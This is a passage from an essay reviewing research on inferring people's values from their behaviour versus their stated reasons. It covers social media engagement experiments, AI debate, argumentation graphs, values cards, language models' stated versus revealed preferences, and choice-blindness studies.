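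People's likes and reposts matched their values reasonably well, but their replies did not, presumably because people reply to argue as well as to agree. Only 6.8% of the recorded engagement was replies, but X's published code had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user liked 93 posts and replied angrily to 7, her replies would count for 189 at that weight and her likes for 93, so an algorithm using these weights would learn mostly from her arguments. It would then show her more posts to argue with, and her replies to some of them would increase the error.

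Epstein and colleagues say they have not tested this mechanism. Their evidence on individual behaviour is also thin: 961 acts of engagement by 149 people over 24 hours, of which only about 65 would have been replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has given the mechanism some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he responded to the study by confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He called the reply predictor the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and said a recent change, which gives extra weight to replies to friends' posts, had cut it by an order of magnitude.

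A June 2026 audit, from shortly before that change, still found a marked difference between X's two feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and political content than the feed of followed accounts. The algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning content by 22% for left-leaning users and cut left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. This fits the difference between the parties in Epstein and colleagues' results but doesn't explain that difference.

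For value learning, the table of likes and replies is probably more useful than the main result. It suggests that some behaviour is decent evidence of values, and that problems arise when a system treats every action as the same kind of evidence. But a like is close to a statement, which may be why likes agree with what people say about themselves. A designer who gives likes more weight because they match users' stated values has already decided to trust those statements.

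### Valued, or merely compelling

If people spend less time on a site once its toxic posts are hidden, did they value those posts? *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2022 on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension kept a randomly chosen group from seeing any post or comment that software predicted at least three in ten people would find toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It hid just under 7% of what the group would have seen.

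Those users spent 9.2% less time on Facebook on their computers, a drop of about 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer adverts there. Their time on YouTube fell by 6.8%, while their time on Twitter did not change significantly. They spent nearly two more minutes a day on other social media sites, such as Reddit.

The revealed-preference reading is that the extension made the sites worse, so users went elsewhere. The other reading is that a user may dislike toxic posts but be unable to resist the comments beneath them, so hiding the posts would cut her time on the site and leave her better off. The fall in time fits both readings, but users also clicked to open comment sections 24% less on Facebook and 13% less on Twitter, while public reactions such as likes and reposts did not clearly fall on either. Toxic posts therefore seemed to draw people into looking more than into endorsing.

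To distinguish between these interpretations, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 4,120 people practised copying social media posts. Some copied a post expressing hatred of Black people, and others copied the same post with one word changed so that it expressed hatred of Mondays. A further group copied either an insult containing a swear word or a politer version. Everyone could click to see comments, but earned no extra money for doing so. They then said how much they would want to be paid to copy 100 more posts, in an auction designed to make honest answers the best strategy.

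People were 18% more likely to open the comments under the toxic versions. But they did not accept less money to read more such posts, as they should have if clicking showed that they enjoyed them. After the racist post, they asked for about 62 cents more, on an average of around $13.60, and rated the posts as less entertaining. After the version with swearing, they asked for the same amount as after the polite one, and rated the posts as more entertaining.

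This is decent evidence that a post can attract clicks without being welcome, but it is weaker than it looks. The 62-cent figure was no longer statistically significant among people who understood all the instructions, and each kind of toxicity was represented by only one post. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they removed the abstract's statement that engagement and welfare need not go together. In the original browser experiment, hiding toxic posts had no significant effect on users' well-being or on what they would pay to keep the extension, though only about half of them answered those questions.

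A later experiment suggests that toxic posts do more than capture people's attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 users. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so general disruption to the feed does not explain the result.

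Loneliness rose too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and organisations. The researchers think that toxic posts often tell users what their friends and political allies are fighting about, and that users lose touch with those people when the posts disappear. Of the political posts that the extension hid and whose side could be identified, most came from the user's own side.

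The experiment shows that an outsider who decides for users that certain posts only exploit them may make them worse off. It doesn't show that the users valued toxicity. Anna might think her cousin's rants are disgraceful and still feel cut off when they vanish. If she valued keeping up with her cousin, the rants were a bad way to do it, but no one could tell that from her clicks or a toxicity score.

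Platform operators have reason to doubt that users would be happier without offensive posts. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) distinguishes low-quality content, which attracts clicks but typically drives users away in the longer run, from "sensitive" content such as nudity, bad language and extreme politics. Reducing sensitive content often makes users *less* likely to keep coming back. In the crisps model, system 2 decides whether to come back, so this would be evidence that people want some sensitive content on reflection. In practice, people also open apps out of habit, so their return is weaker evidence of what they want on reflection than the model implies.

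Researchers have looked for the effects of habit and poor self-control by paying people to use social media less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered users $2.50 for each hour they cut, and use fell by 56 minutes a day (reported in Beknazar-Yuzbashev et al., 2025). The users evidently valued that time very little when offered money to give it up. The payment alone does not show how much of their use came from poor self-control, because people will also give up a mild pleasure for money.

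### Feeds built by researchers

Most of these studies had to work around algorithms that the companies control. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so a team led by the psychologist William Brady wrote its own. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of very frequent posters, lowered the chance of toxic posts and raised the chance of constructive ones.

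Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised the amount of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months, but it is evidence that a feed can have less outrage without being duller.

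In a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, using five rankings meant to reduce hostility between political camps. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the rankings slightly reduced users' dislike of the other party, but users also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. A ranking can therefore reduce hostility without giving users a better experience, and time spent did not reliably indicate either effect.

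In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), other researchers let users set weights on the values they wanted their feeds to express. The resulting feeds fitted users' personal values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". He also speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views, which is not one of the 19 values on his list. If so, a system that learned only from a questionnaire about those values would miss that preference.

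### Enjoyment and approval

These studies leave little doubt that what people do on a feed can differ measurably from what they say they want from it, most clearly where politics is involved. This difference doesn't show that the statements are right and the behaviour wrong. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

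The title favours the ideal preferences, and the lower willingness to come back is a good reason to favour them, since it is a considered choice and not just a remark. But enjoyment matters too. Someone who ideally wants even-handed political reporting but enjoys a sensational opinion piece more may have an accurate idea of her values or an inflated idea of the sort of person she ought to be.

People's considered judgements may also depend on the feed itself. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, in which switching on X's algorithmic feed appeared to make their political opinions more conservative. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. If a platform then asked those users which political posts they wanted to see, and ranked posts by their answers, it would partly be learning preferences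 that its own feed had shaped.

Even an uninfluenced answer might not reveal the user's reason for giving it. Users in Milli and colleagues' study could say yes, no or that they were indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one in front of them. A user who said no to an angry tweet from the other party might have been objecting to the anger or to the party. Under the first interpretation, a feed would show her politer tweets from that party, but under the second it would show her none of the party's tweets.

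## How values can be learned from arguments

A feed could find out what a user disliked about an angry tweet by asking her why she rejected it. Argument-based value learning depends on answers of this kind. The case for relying on them has four premises:

1. People's actions often fail to express their values.
2. Someone who justifies a choice endorses the values she cites.
3. Values that she still endorses after hearing criticism are closer to what she really values than a choice she never examined.
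4. Reasons carry over to new cases better than choices do.

If all four are true, a system that learns from people's reasons, and from how well those reasons stand up to criticism, should infer their values more accurately than one that only observes their choices.

Smokers, savers and social media users provide plenty of evidence for the first premise. Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, adds that people are often unsure how to resolve an ethical question, especially one raised by a new technology. For example, the British government could not have learned how to regulate research on human embryos from any record of past choices. It appointed the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, which led to a law in 1990. Modgil wants people and AI systems to argue such questions through together, and calls this "value deliberation"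 to distinguish it from value learning.

The second premise, that people who offer a reason mostly mean it, is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Their theorem covers Anna's reasons as well as her purchases, because what she says is part of her behaviour. Her words are consistent with some planner that makes her praise exactly the things she cares nothing about. Like the third premise, the second premise is also partly a claim about psychology that could turn out to be false.

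### Asking in light of an argument

Developers usually ask people "Do you prefer A or B?" to collect their preferences. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests asking "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" instead. The direct question tends to produce a quick, intuitive answer, which may reflect a bias or a gap in the person's knowledge. For instance, few people could say offhand whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, because the answer depends on both medicine and law.

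Hiring shows how much the form of a question could affect what a system learns about people's values. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job adverts with about 5,000 CVs, randomly assigning each a name that sounded white or African American. The CVs with white-sounding names got significantly more replies. A system trained on employers' answers to "Should we call this applicant back?" would learn this discrimination as if it were something they valued. If someone first pointed out to the employers that two CVs were identical apart from the name, at least some would presumably change their answer, and a system trained on the new answers would learn something closer to what they would defend. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes a similar experiment but reports no results.

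The proposal's ideal is the answer a person would give with unlimited time and knowledge, after someone had pointed out her biases. The paper calls this *reflective equilibrium*, a term philosophers usually use for the state in which a person's judgements and principles agree after she has revised each in light of the other. The paper expresses doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, and cites the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone shell. If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors will not leave a complete set of values.

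Whoever picks argument S can steer the answer. *Debate* is meant to deal with this problem by having two AI systems look for the best arguments on opposite sides. Each system proposes an answer to a question, and they take turns supporting their own answer and attacking the other's. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, developers can train them through repeated play, much as they train systems to play Go. The developers hope that the best strategy is to give true and useful answers.

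In the paper's example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the Alaska system has no answer, and Bali wins. The judge has followed only one of many possible lines of argument, but that may be enough. A skilled debater would have raised its strongest objection, so if that one failed, the others would probably have failed too. For example, if the Alaska system had objected that Bali was too hot, the Bali system could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. If the Alaska system had then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, the Bali system could have replied that it was January.

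Almost all of these moves concern facts, which helps value learning. Without the debate, someone might choose Alaska because she thinks her passport will be late, just as Anna might turn her thermostat to 25 degrees because she misunderstands her heating. The debate rules out the passport explanation. The only claim about values is that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, and only she can check it.

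Debate works only if the judge can check something. In the paper's simple example, two people argue over whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, and the judge cannot see it. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. The honest one tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel exposes the lie, and in informal games the honest player usually won. In a dispute about what someone values, there is no comparable evidence to check, only that person's own judgement. The paper therefore predicts that debate will help good judges and amplify the biases of poor ones.

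### Working out which arguments stand

Debate leaves the judge to weigh the arguments in her head. Researchers in computational argumentation try to calculate the result instead, mostly with a method that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. They draw a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. They then look for a set of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. No member of the set may attack another, and the set must defend its members, so that if an outsider attacks one of them, some member attacks the outsider. In symbols, with $Y \to X$ for "Y attacks X", a set $E$ defends its members if

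$$\text{for every } X \in E \text{ and every } Y \to X, \text{ there is some } Z \in E \text{ with } Z \to Y$$

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues apply this to their example of the traveller who picks Miami over Dubai. Her conversation with the assistant contains three arguments:

- A: Go to Dubai, because it suits her budget and her taste in weather and landscape.
- B: Go to Miami, for the same reasons.
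- C: Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International.

A and B attack each other, because she can take only one of the trips. C attacks A. (The paper first has C attacking B, evidently a slip, since a later passage has C attacking A.) We can also imagine that a year later the assistant finds a fourth argument, D, based on a new report that Dubai has ended these practices. D attacks C. The table shows which arguments stand at each stage.

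| What the assistant has to go on | Attacks | Arguments that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Her budget and tastes | A and B on each other | Either A or B |
| She prefers Miami but gives no reason | B on A | B |
| She objects to Dubai's labour practices | A and B on each other, C on A | B and C |
| A later report says the practices have ended | The same, and D on C | D, with either A or B |

In the second row, her preference for B cancels A's attack on it, because under the usual rule an attack fails if the person prefers the attacked argument. In the third row, nothing attacks C, so C stands. C defeats A, which was the only argument against B, so B stands too. In the fourth row, D defeats C, so A is no longer defeated and the assistant has to ask her again.

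The second and third rows lead to the same booking, but the assistant has learned much more in the third. It can apply C to other destinations, and it knows what would make the objection no longer apply. An assistant that knew only that she chose Miami would keep avoiding Dubai after the reforms. It might also easily conclude that she dislikes deserts or long flights, which the assistant in the third row has no reason to do.

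However, the conversation doesn't show how much she cares about labour practices. Miami suited her just as well, so she gave up nothing by rejecting Dubai. If Dubai had been 1,000 euros cheaper, she might have gone there with a slightly bad conscience. The assistant would learn more by watching her choose between a cheap trip and an ethical one than by hearing another reason.

The assistant also needs to know what to ask. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues rely on *argument schemes*, templates for common patterns of reasoning. A and B both fit a template for practical arguments: in these circumstances, doing this will achieve a goal and so promote a value, here pleasure. The template has sixteen "critical questions", and the traveller's objection gives her answer to one of them, whether the action would harm some other value. An assistant could go through such questions to discover considerations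 she had not thought to mention.

Some rules of this method suit joint decisions better than value learning. If the traveller had said only that Dubai's labour practices are unethical, her objection would not count until someone supplied evidence for it. This is sensible for deciding where to go, but an assistant trying to learn what she cares about can learn it from the objection itself, with or without evidence from Amnesty International. Even a false belief can reveal a person's values, as Othello's belief about Desdemona does.

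People can argue about their priorities in the same way. In another invented dialogue, a user wants abortion made illegal because all humans have a right to life. The assistant raises a woman's right to choose, the user replies that the right to life takes precedence, and the assistant asks why. Modgil explains how the graph can include her reason for ranking one argument above the other, as an attack on the weaker argument's attack on the stronger. The assistant could also ask about the death penalty. If she supports it, she has contradicted herself, and she might revise her principle to say that all humans have a right to life except those who take the life of another. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call this an inquiry dialogue, because the assistant is meant to explore her reasoning with her rather than win her over. They set out a research programme and report no experiment with users.

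Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) tested the mathematics of attack graphs in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, but nobody in their experiment gave reasons. Their "arguments" are paths through a maze, and two paths attack each other if they are more than a certain distance apart at any step. A person watches pairs of conflicting paths and says which path in each pair she prefers. The method then extends her answers to similar paths. Suppose two paths run close together on the left of the maze and two on the right. If she prefers one of the left paths to one of the right ones, the method ranks both left paths above both right ones, which turns one comparison into four. It then trains a reward model on all the comparisons in the usual way.

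Ward and colleagues generated 100 random paths, each 20 steps long, and used the method to extend 100 human preferences to 4,115 comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted preferences with 84.7% test accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on the original 100. With 200 preferences, the advantage in accuracy disappeared (89.3% against 89.6%), although a simulated agent trained on the extended comparisons still ended up nearer the goal. When the researchers alternated between collecting preferences and retraining the agent, their method did worse than the standard one. The experiment shows that a graph of attacks can help a reward model learn more from a small number of choices. It leaves open whether reasons are better evidence than choices, because a preference for one path does not reveal what the person likes about it.

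### Whether reasons carry over to new cases

The fourth premise is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the assistant can think of three equally likely explanations for the traveller's choice of Miami: labour practices, a shorter flight, or better nightlife. For her next holiday, she can go to a resort with a good labour record and a long flight, or to one with a poor record, a short flight and the same nightlife. If the assistant knows only that she chose Miami, it should give her a 50% chance of picking the resort with the good record.

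If she has said that she objects to Dubai's labour practices, the assistant must judge how likely it is that this was her real reason. If it is 90% sure, and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two explanations, the chance rises to 92.5%. If it is only 50% sure, the chance is 62.5%. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the second. Because a reason can apply to many new cases, an insincere or mistaken one will mislead the assistant in all of them.

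LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues more generally that value alignment of any complexity requires language. The argument starts from principal–agent problems, in which someone delegates a task to another person whose aims may differ from hers. For example, a mechanic might recommend unnecessary repairs and get away with it because he knows more about the car than its owner does. If she knew everything he knew, she could write a contract that controlled him completely, however greedy he was. LaCroix infers that these problems are mainly about missing information, and argues that aligning an AI system with human values has the same structure. Solving such a problem requires communicating the information, and more complex information requires a richer means of communication, of which language is uniquely rich.

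On this account, language is rich because it is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. People can therefore express an unlimited number of things with a limited vocabulary and a limited set of rules. Some phrases, such as "cute dog", only overlap two categories. LaCroix emphasises combinations that do more than this and depend on small function words such as "except". The user who grants everyone a right to life except those who take a life has stated a general principle and its limits in one sentence. To show the same thing through her choices, she would have to face a case of each kind, and an observer would have to guess what distinguished them.

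This supports the fourth premise by explaining how words can describe cases that a person has never faced. But it applies to language in general, not just to reasons. Although "Book me a week in Miami" is compositional, the assistant learns no more from it about the traveller's next holiday than it would from a click. The comparison with mechanics is also imperfect, because the mechanic hides what he knows from the car owner, while an AI assistant lacks something that its user knows, or half knows. Language can carry information in either direction, but only if the person can put it into words, which she often can't.

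LaCroix also limits the claim to complex problems. For a narrow task with plenty of data, such as recommending routes on Google Maps, what is learned from people's choices may generalise well enough.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, come closer to a direct test. They asked 21 people to teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Each participant watched short clips of a simulated farm, a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards with different owners. In the clips, one owner picked apples, collected rubbish and sometimes wandered into a neighbour's orchard.

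The system chose a handful of clips that were as different from one another as possible and asked the participant to explain, in one to three sentences per clip, whether the behaviour was respectful. A language model then guessed what her judgements depended on, for instance whether the farmer stayed in his own orchard, and suggested other things she might consider, such as whether he stole apples. She could correct the guess, add considerations and reassess the clips. Finally, the system asked her about a clip whose classification was particularly uncertain. Everything she had said went into the instructions for a language model, which judged new clips on her behalf. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

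Participants then labelled 50 clips. The researchers used 20 of them to test how well each method predicted a participant's labels, and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks that learned from labels without reasons.

| What the system learned from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explanations, reflection and follow-up | 68% |
| First explanations only | 59% |
| 30 of the person's own labels, without reasons | 59% |
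| 30 labels from each participant, pooled | 48% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing gives about 50%. The pooled model did no better than guessing, because participants disagreed about what respect involves. Together they mentioned twelve features of the farmer's behaviour. One participant used a single feature, three used seven, and only two participants used the same set.

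A few explained examples were therefore as informative as 30 unexplained ones, and adding reflection improved the result by nine percentage points. This supports the fourth premise, but other differences between the methods may have contributed. The explanations went to a large language model that already had a good deal of information about respect, whereas the labels went to a small neural network with no prior information. A fairer test would also have given the language model the labels alone. The reflective version also had more feedback to learn from than the version with only first explanations.

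The nine-point gain from reflection is also hard to interpret because Blair and colleagues collected the labels after the conversation. If the system's suggestions had changed a participant's idea of respect, her labels would reflect the new idea, and her first explanations would predict them less well. Part of the gain could therefore come from the system changing participants' views rather than understanding them better.

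### Values cards and the moral graph

When people mean different things by "respect", a system learns little from hearing that someone values it. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* tries to solve this with *values cards*. A card lists what someone pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice, leaving out whatever matters only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend checks that it is open and looks for a place where they can talk intimately, but only the intimate talk belongs on her card. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person who values it attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself.

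The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices, or what someone they admired had paid attention to. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

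To build the *moral graph*, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moves from living by one card to living by another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If most participants said the character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context, such as advising someone in distress. A typical participant finished the process in 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

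The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked card. They hoped this would rank values informed by expertise more highly. On the abortion question, they identified 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

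The researchers also tested the fourth premise. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own question and the other two, and marked those it would be wise to apply to their own question. They chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time, so the values did not seem tied to the questions that had prompted them. But the software had selected the cards closest in theme to each participant's own, which removed most of the irrelevant ones. Approving of a value for a new case is also easier than predicting what someone would do in it, and the researchers did not test such predictions.

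The graph is also limited as a way to learn one person's values, because it was built to guide a chatbot that serves everybody and its arrows record what most people consider wiser. After the study, 89% of participants said their own card was in a fair position, but an assistant that followed the graph would still sometimes act on a value that its user had seen and rejected. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4 could have influenced the results, since it conducted the interviews and wrote the stories that made each change look like progress.

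### From learned reasons to conduct

Experiments on the values that language models say they hold suggest that an assistant might learn the traveller's objection to exploitative labour and still fail to act on it when booking her next hotel.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, assembled 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. They called their test VALDI. For each situation, a model first rated ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, according to whether good advice should encourage or discourage them. It then gave its advice, once straight away and once after reasoning in four steps. Another language model read the advice and recorded which values it encouraged or discouraged. The researchers scored the match between ratings and advice from 0 to 1, and compared four models on the same 500 situations:

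| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Random answers would have scored about 0.3, so the advice was related to the stated values, but only loosely. Reasoning before giving advice made the match worse for three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while security was more likely to be included in both.

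The scores probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to rate all ten values for every situation, but a piece of advice can only discuss a few, and the researchers counted any value the advice didn't mention as neutral. Suppose a model rates seven values as worth encouraging and gives advice that promotes three of them. The researchers would count the other four as mismatches, although the advice doesn't contradict them. The models also didn't have to justify their ratings, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would act on reasons they had argued for. Three of the models were small or fairly old by 2026, and the newest, Gemini 3 Flash, was the only one that improved with reasoning.

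In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends greatly on how researchers ask the questions. They tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which different values favoured different actions. They then ranked the values by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

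Earlier researchers forced models to choose one of two answers every time. When Mahajan and colleagues let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, but still made them choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much more closely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The extra options filtered out comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many fell to around zero or below.

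Many of the models declined to choose so often that few decisions remained, and the researchers left the neutral answers out of the rankings, so that last result doesn't mean the models acted against their values. The same problem arises when a system learns from people. If Anna cannot rank a job abroad against staying near her father but has to tick one on a form, the form will record a preference she doesn't have, and her later conduct may seem to contradict it.

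Mahajan and colleagues also tried to remedy the inconsistency by giving each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models acted more consistently with their stated values, but many became less consistent, including all the models in Anthropic's Claude family. Rakshit and colleagues had more success with checking the finished advice. When a second system compared GPT-4o's advice with the model's stated values and rewrote it where they differed, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 after two rounds. Correcting the reasoning instead raised it only from 0.43 to 0.44. The same software identified values during the rewriting and in the final scoring, which could account for some of the gain, but human judges who expressed a preference also favoured the rewritten advice about two-thirds of the time. A travel assistant would therefore probably do better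 to check each finished itinerary against the traveller's objection to exploitative labour than to rely on including the objection in its instructions.

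## Whether the reasons people give state their values

The case for learning values from reasons assumes that people who justify a choice endorse the values they cite. Checking every itinerary against the traveller's objection to exploitative labour, for example, is worthwhile only if she meant it. Psychologists have been collecting evidence against this assumption for nearly half a century, though not all of it counts against the same claim.

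### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers favoured the pairs further to the right, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

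In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such cues raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

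People can even get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, though they were essentially the same in both versions.

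Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. Some direct evidence came from a study in which students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but most students who had read them thought they had added to its impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported. If people who had an experience explain it no better than people who didn't, they are probably not consulting any private record of it.

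The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They deliberately looked for situations where people would be wrong. A shopper who denied that position mattered may have been afraid of looking silly, and a student who said her mother used Tide may have named a real cause that the word pair only strengthened. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people who think aloud during a task report fairly accurately on what they are attending to. An assistant that asks "why did you choose that?" afterwards gets the less reliable kind of report.

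### Endorsing a reason without having acted on it

The main defence of using stated reasons is that value learning does not need to identify what caused a choice. A justification can be wrong about the cause and still express what the person endorses. Suppose a shopper chooses a pair of stockings because it is on the right, but says she chose it for its finer knit, when the knit is no finer than the others. She may well like a fine knit all the same. If so, an assistant that looks for one next time will please her more than an assistant that acts on the true cause and buys whichever pair is on the right.

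The philosopher Richard Moran gives this reply a deeper basis in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone asks you why you hold a view, you normally answer by considering what counts in favour of it rather than searching your mind for causes. Your answer is more like a commitment than a report. If Anna says she supports a carbon tax because it will cut emissions, other people can hold her to that, and if the tax turns out to raise emissions, she owes them another reason or a change of mind. A psychologist might know better than she does what first made her support the tax. But it is partly up to her whether she stands by the reason, and she decides that in giving her answer.

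If this is right, Nisbett and Wilson's findings barely weaken the premise. They show that justifying reasons are often not motivating reasons. A learner can still use Anna's reasons to infer what she endorses, but it should not use them to predict how often she will act on them.

Even so, if people cite whatever an outsider would find plausible, many of them may give the same reasons. Nearly everyone who buys stockings can cite quality. If every shopper does, a learner gets true information about each of them but learns very little about how they differ.

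The reply also assumes that the reason expresses a stable judgement. The shopper would presumably still favour a fine knit if asked again tomorrow, but other experiments suggest that people's judgements on much more important matters can be less stable.

### Defending the opposite answer

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they later said they had noticed. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*.

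The reasons people gave for choices they had not made were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people mentioned features that only the face in the photo they were holding had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other face. A few instead praised something about the face they had originally picked.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, obtained a similar result with moral opinions, which people are more likely to have considered than a stranger's face. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came away with it,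 uncovering versions of some statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked her to explain her answer.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. The accepted reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points. Some involved strong opinions, since nearly a third of reversals from one end of the scale to the other went uncorrected. Three judges then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which statements had changed. They agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had first said.

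Distinguishing causes from endorsements does not explain away this result. If someone argues for surveillance a few minutes after opposing it, she can hardly be expressing the same settled judgement both times. A defender of reasons can say at most that she cares about both privacy and safety, and that the altered page led her to speak up for safety. Each reason might then reflect something she values, but neither would show which she values more. A learner that only listed her values might lose little accuracy, but one that used her reasons to rank those values, or to override her choices, could get her position on surveillance backwards.

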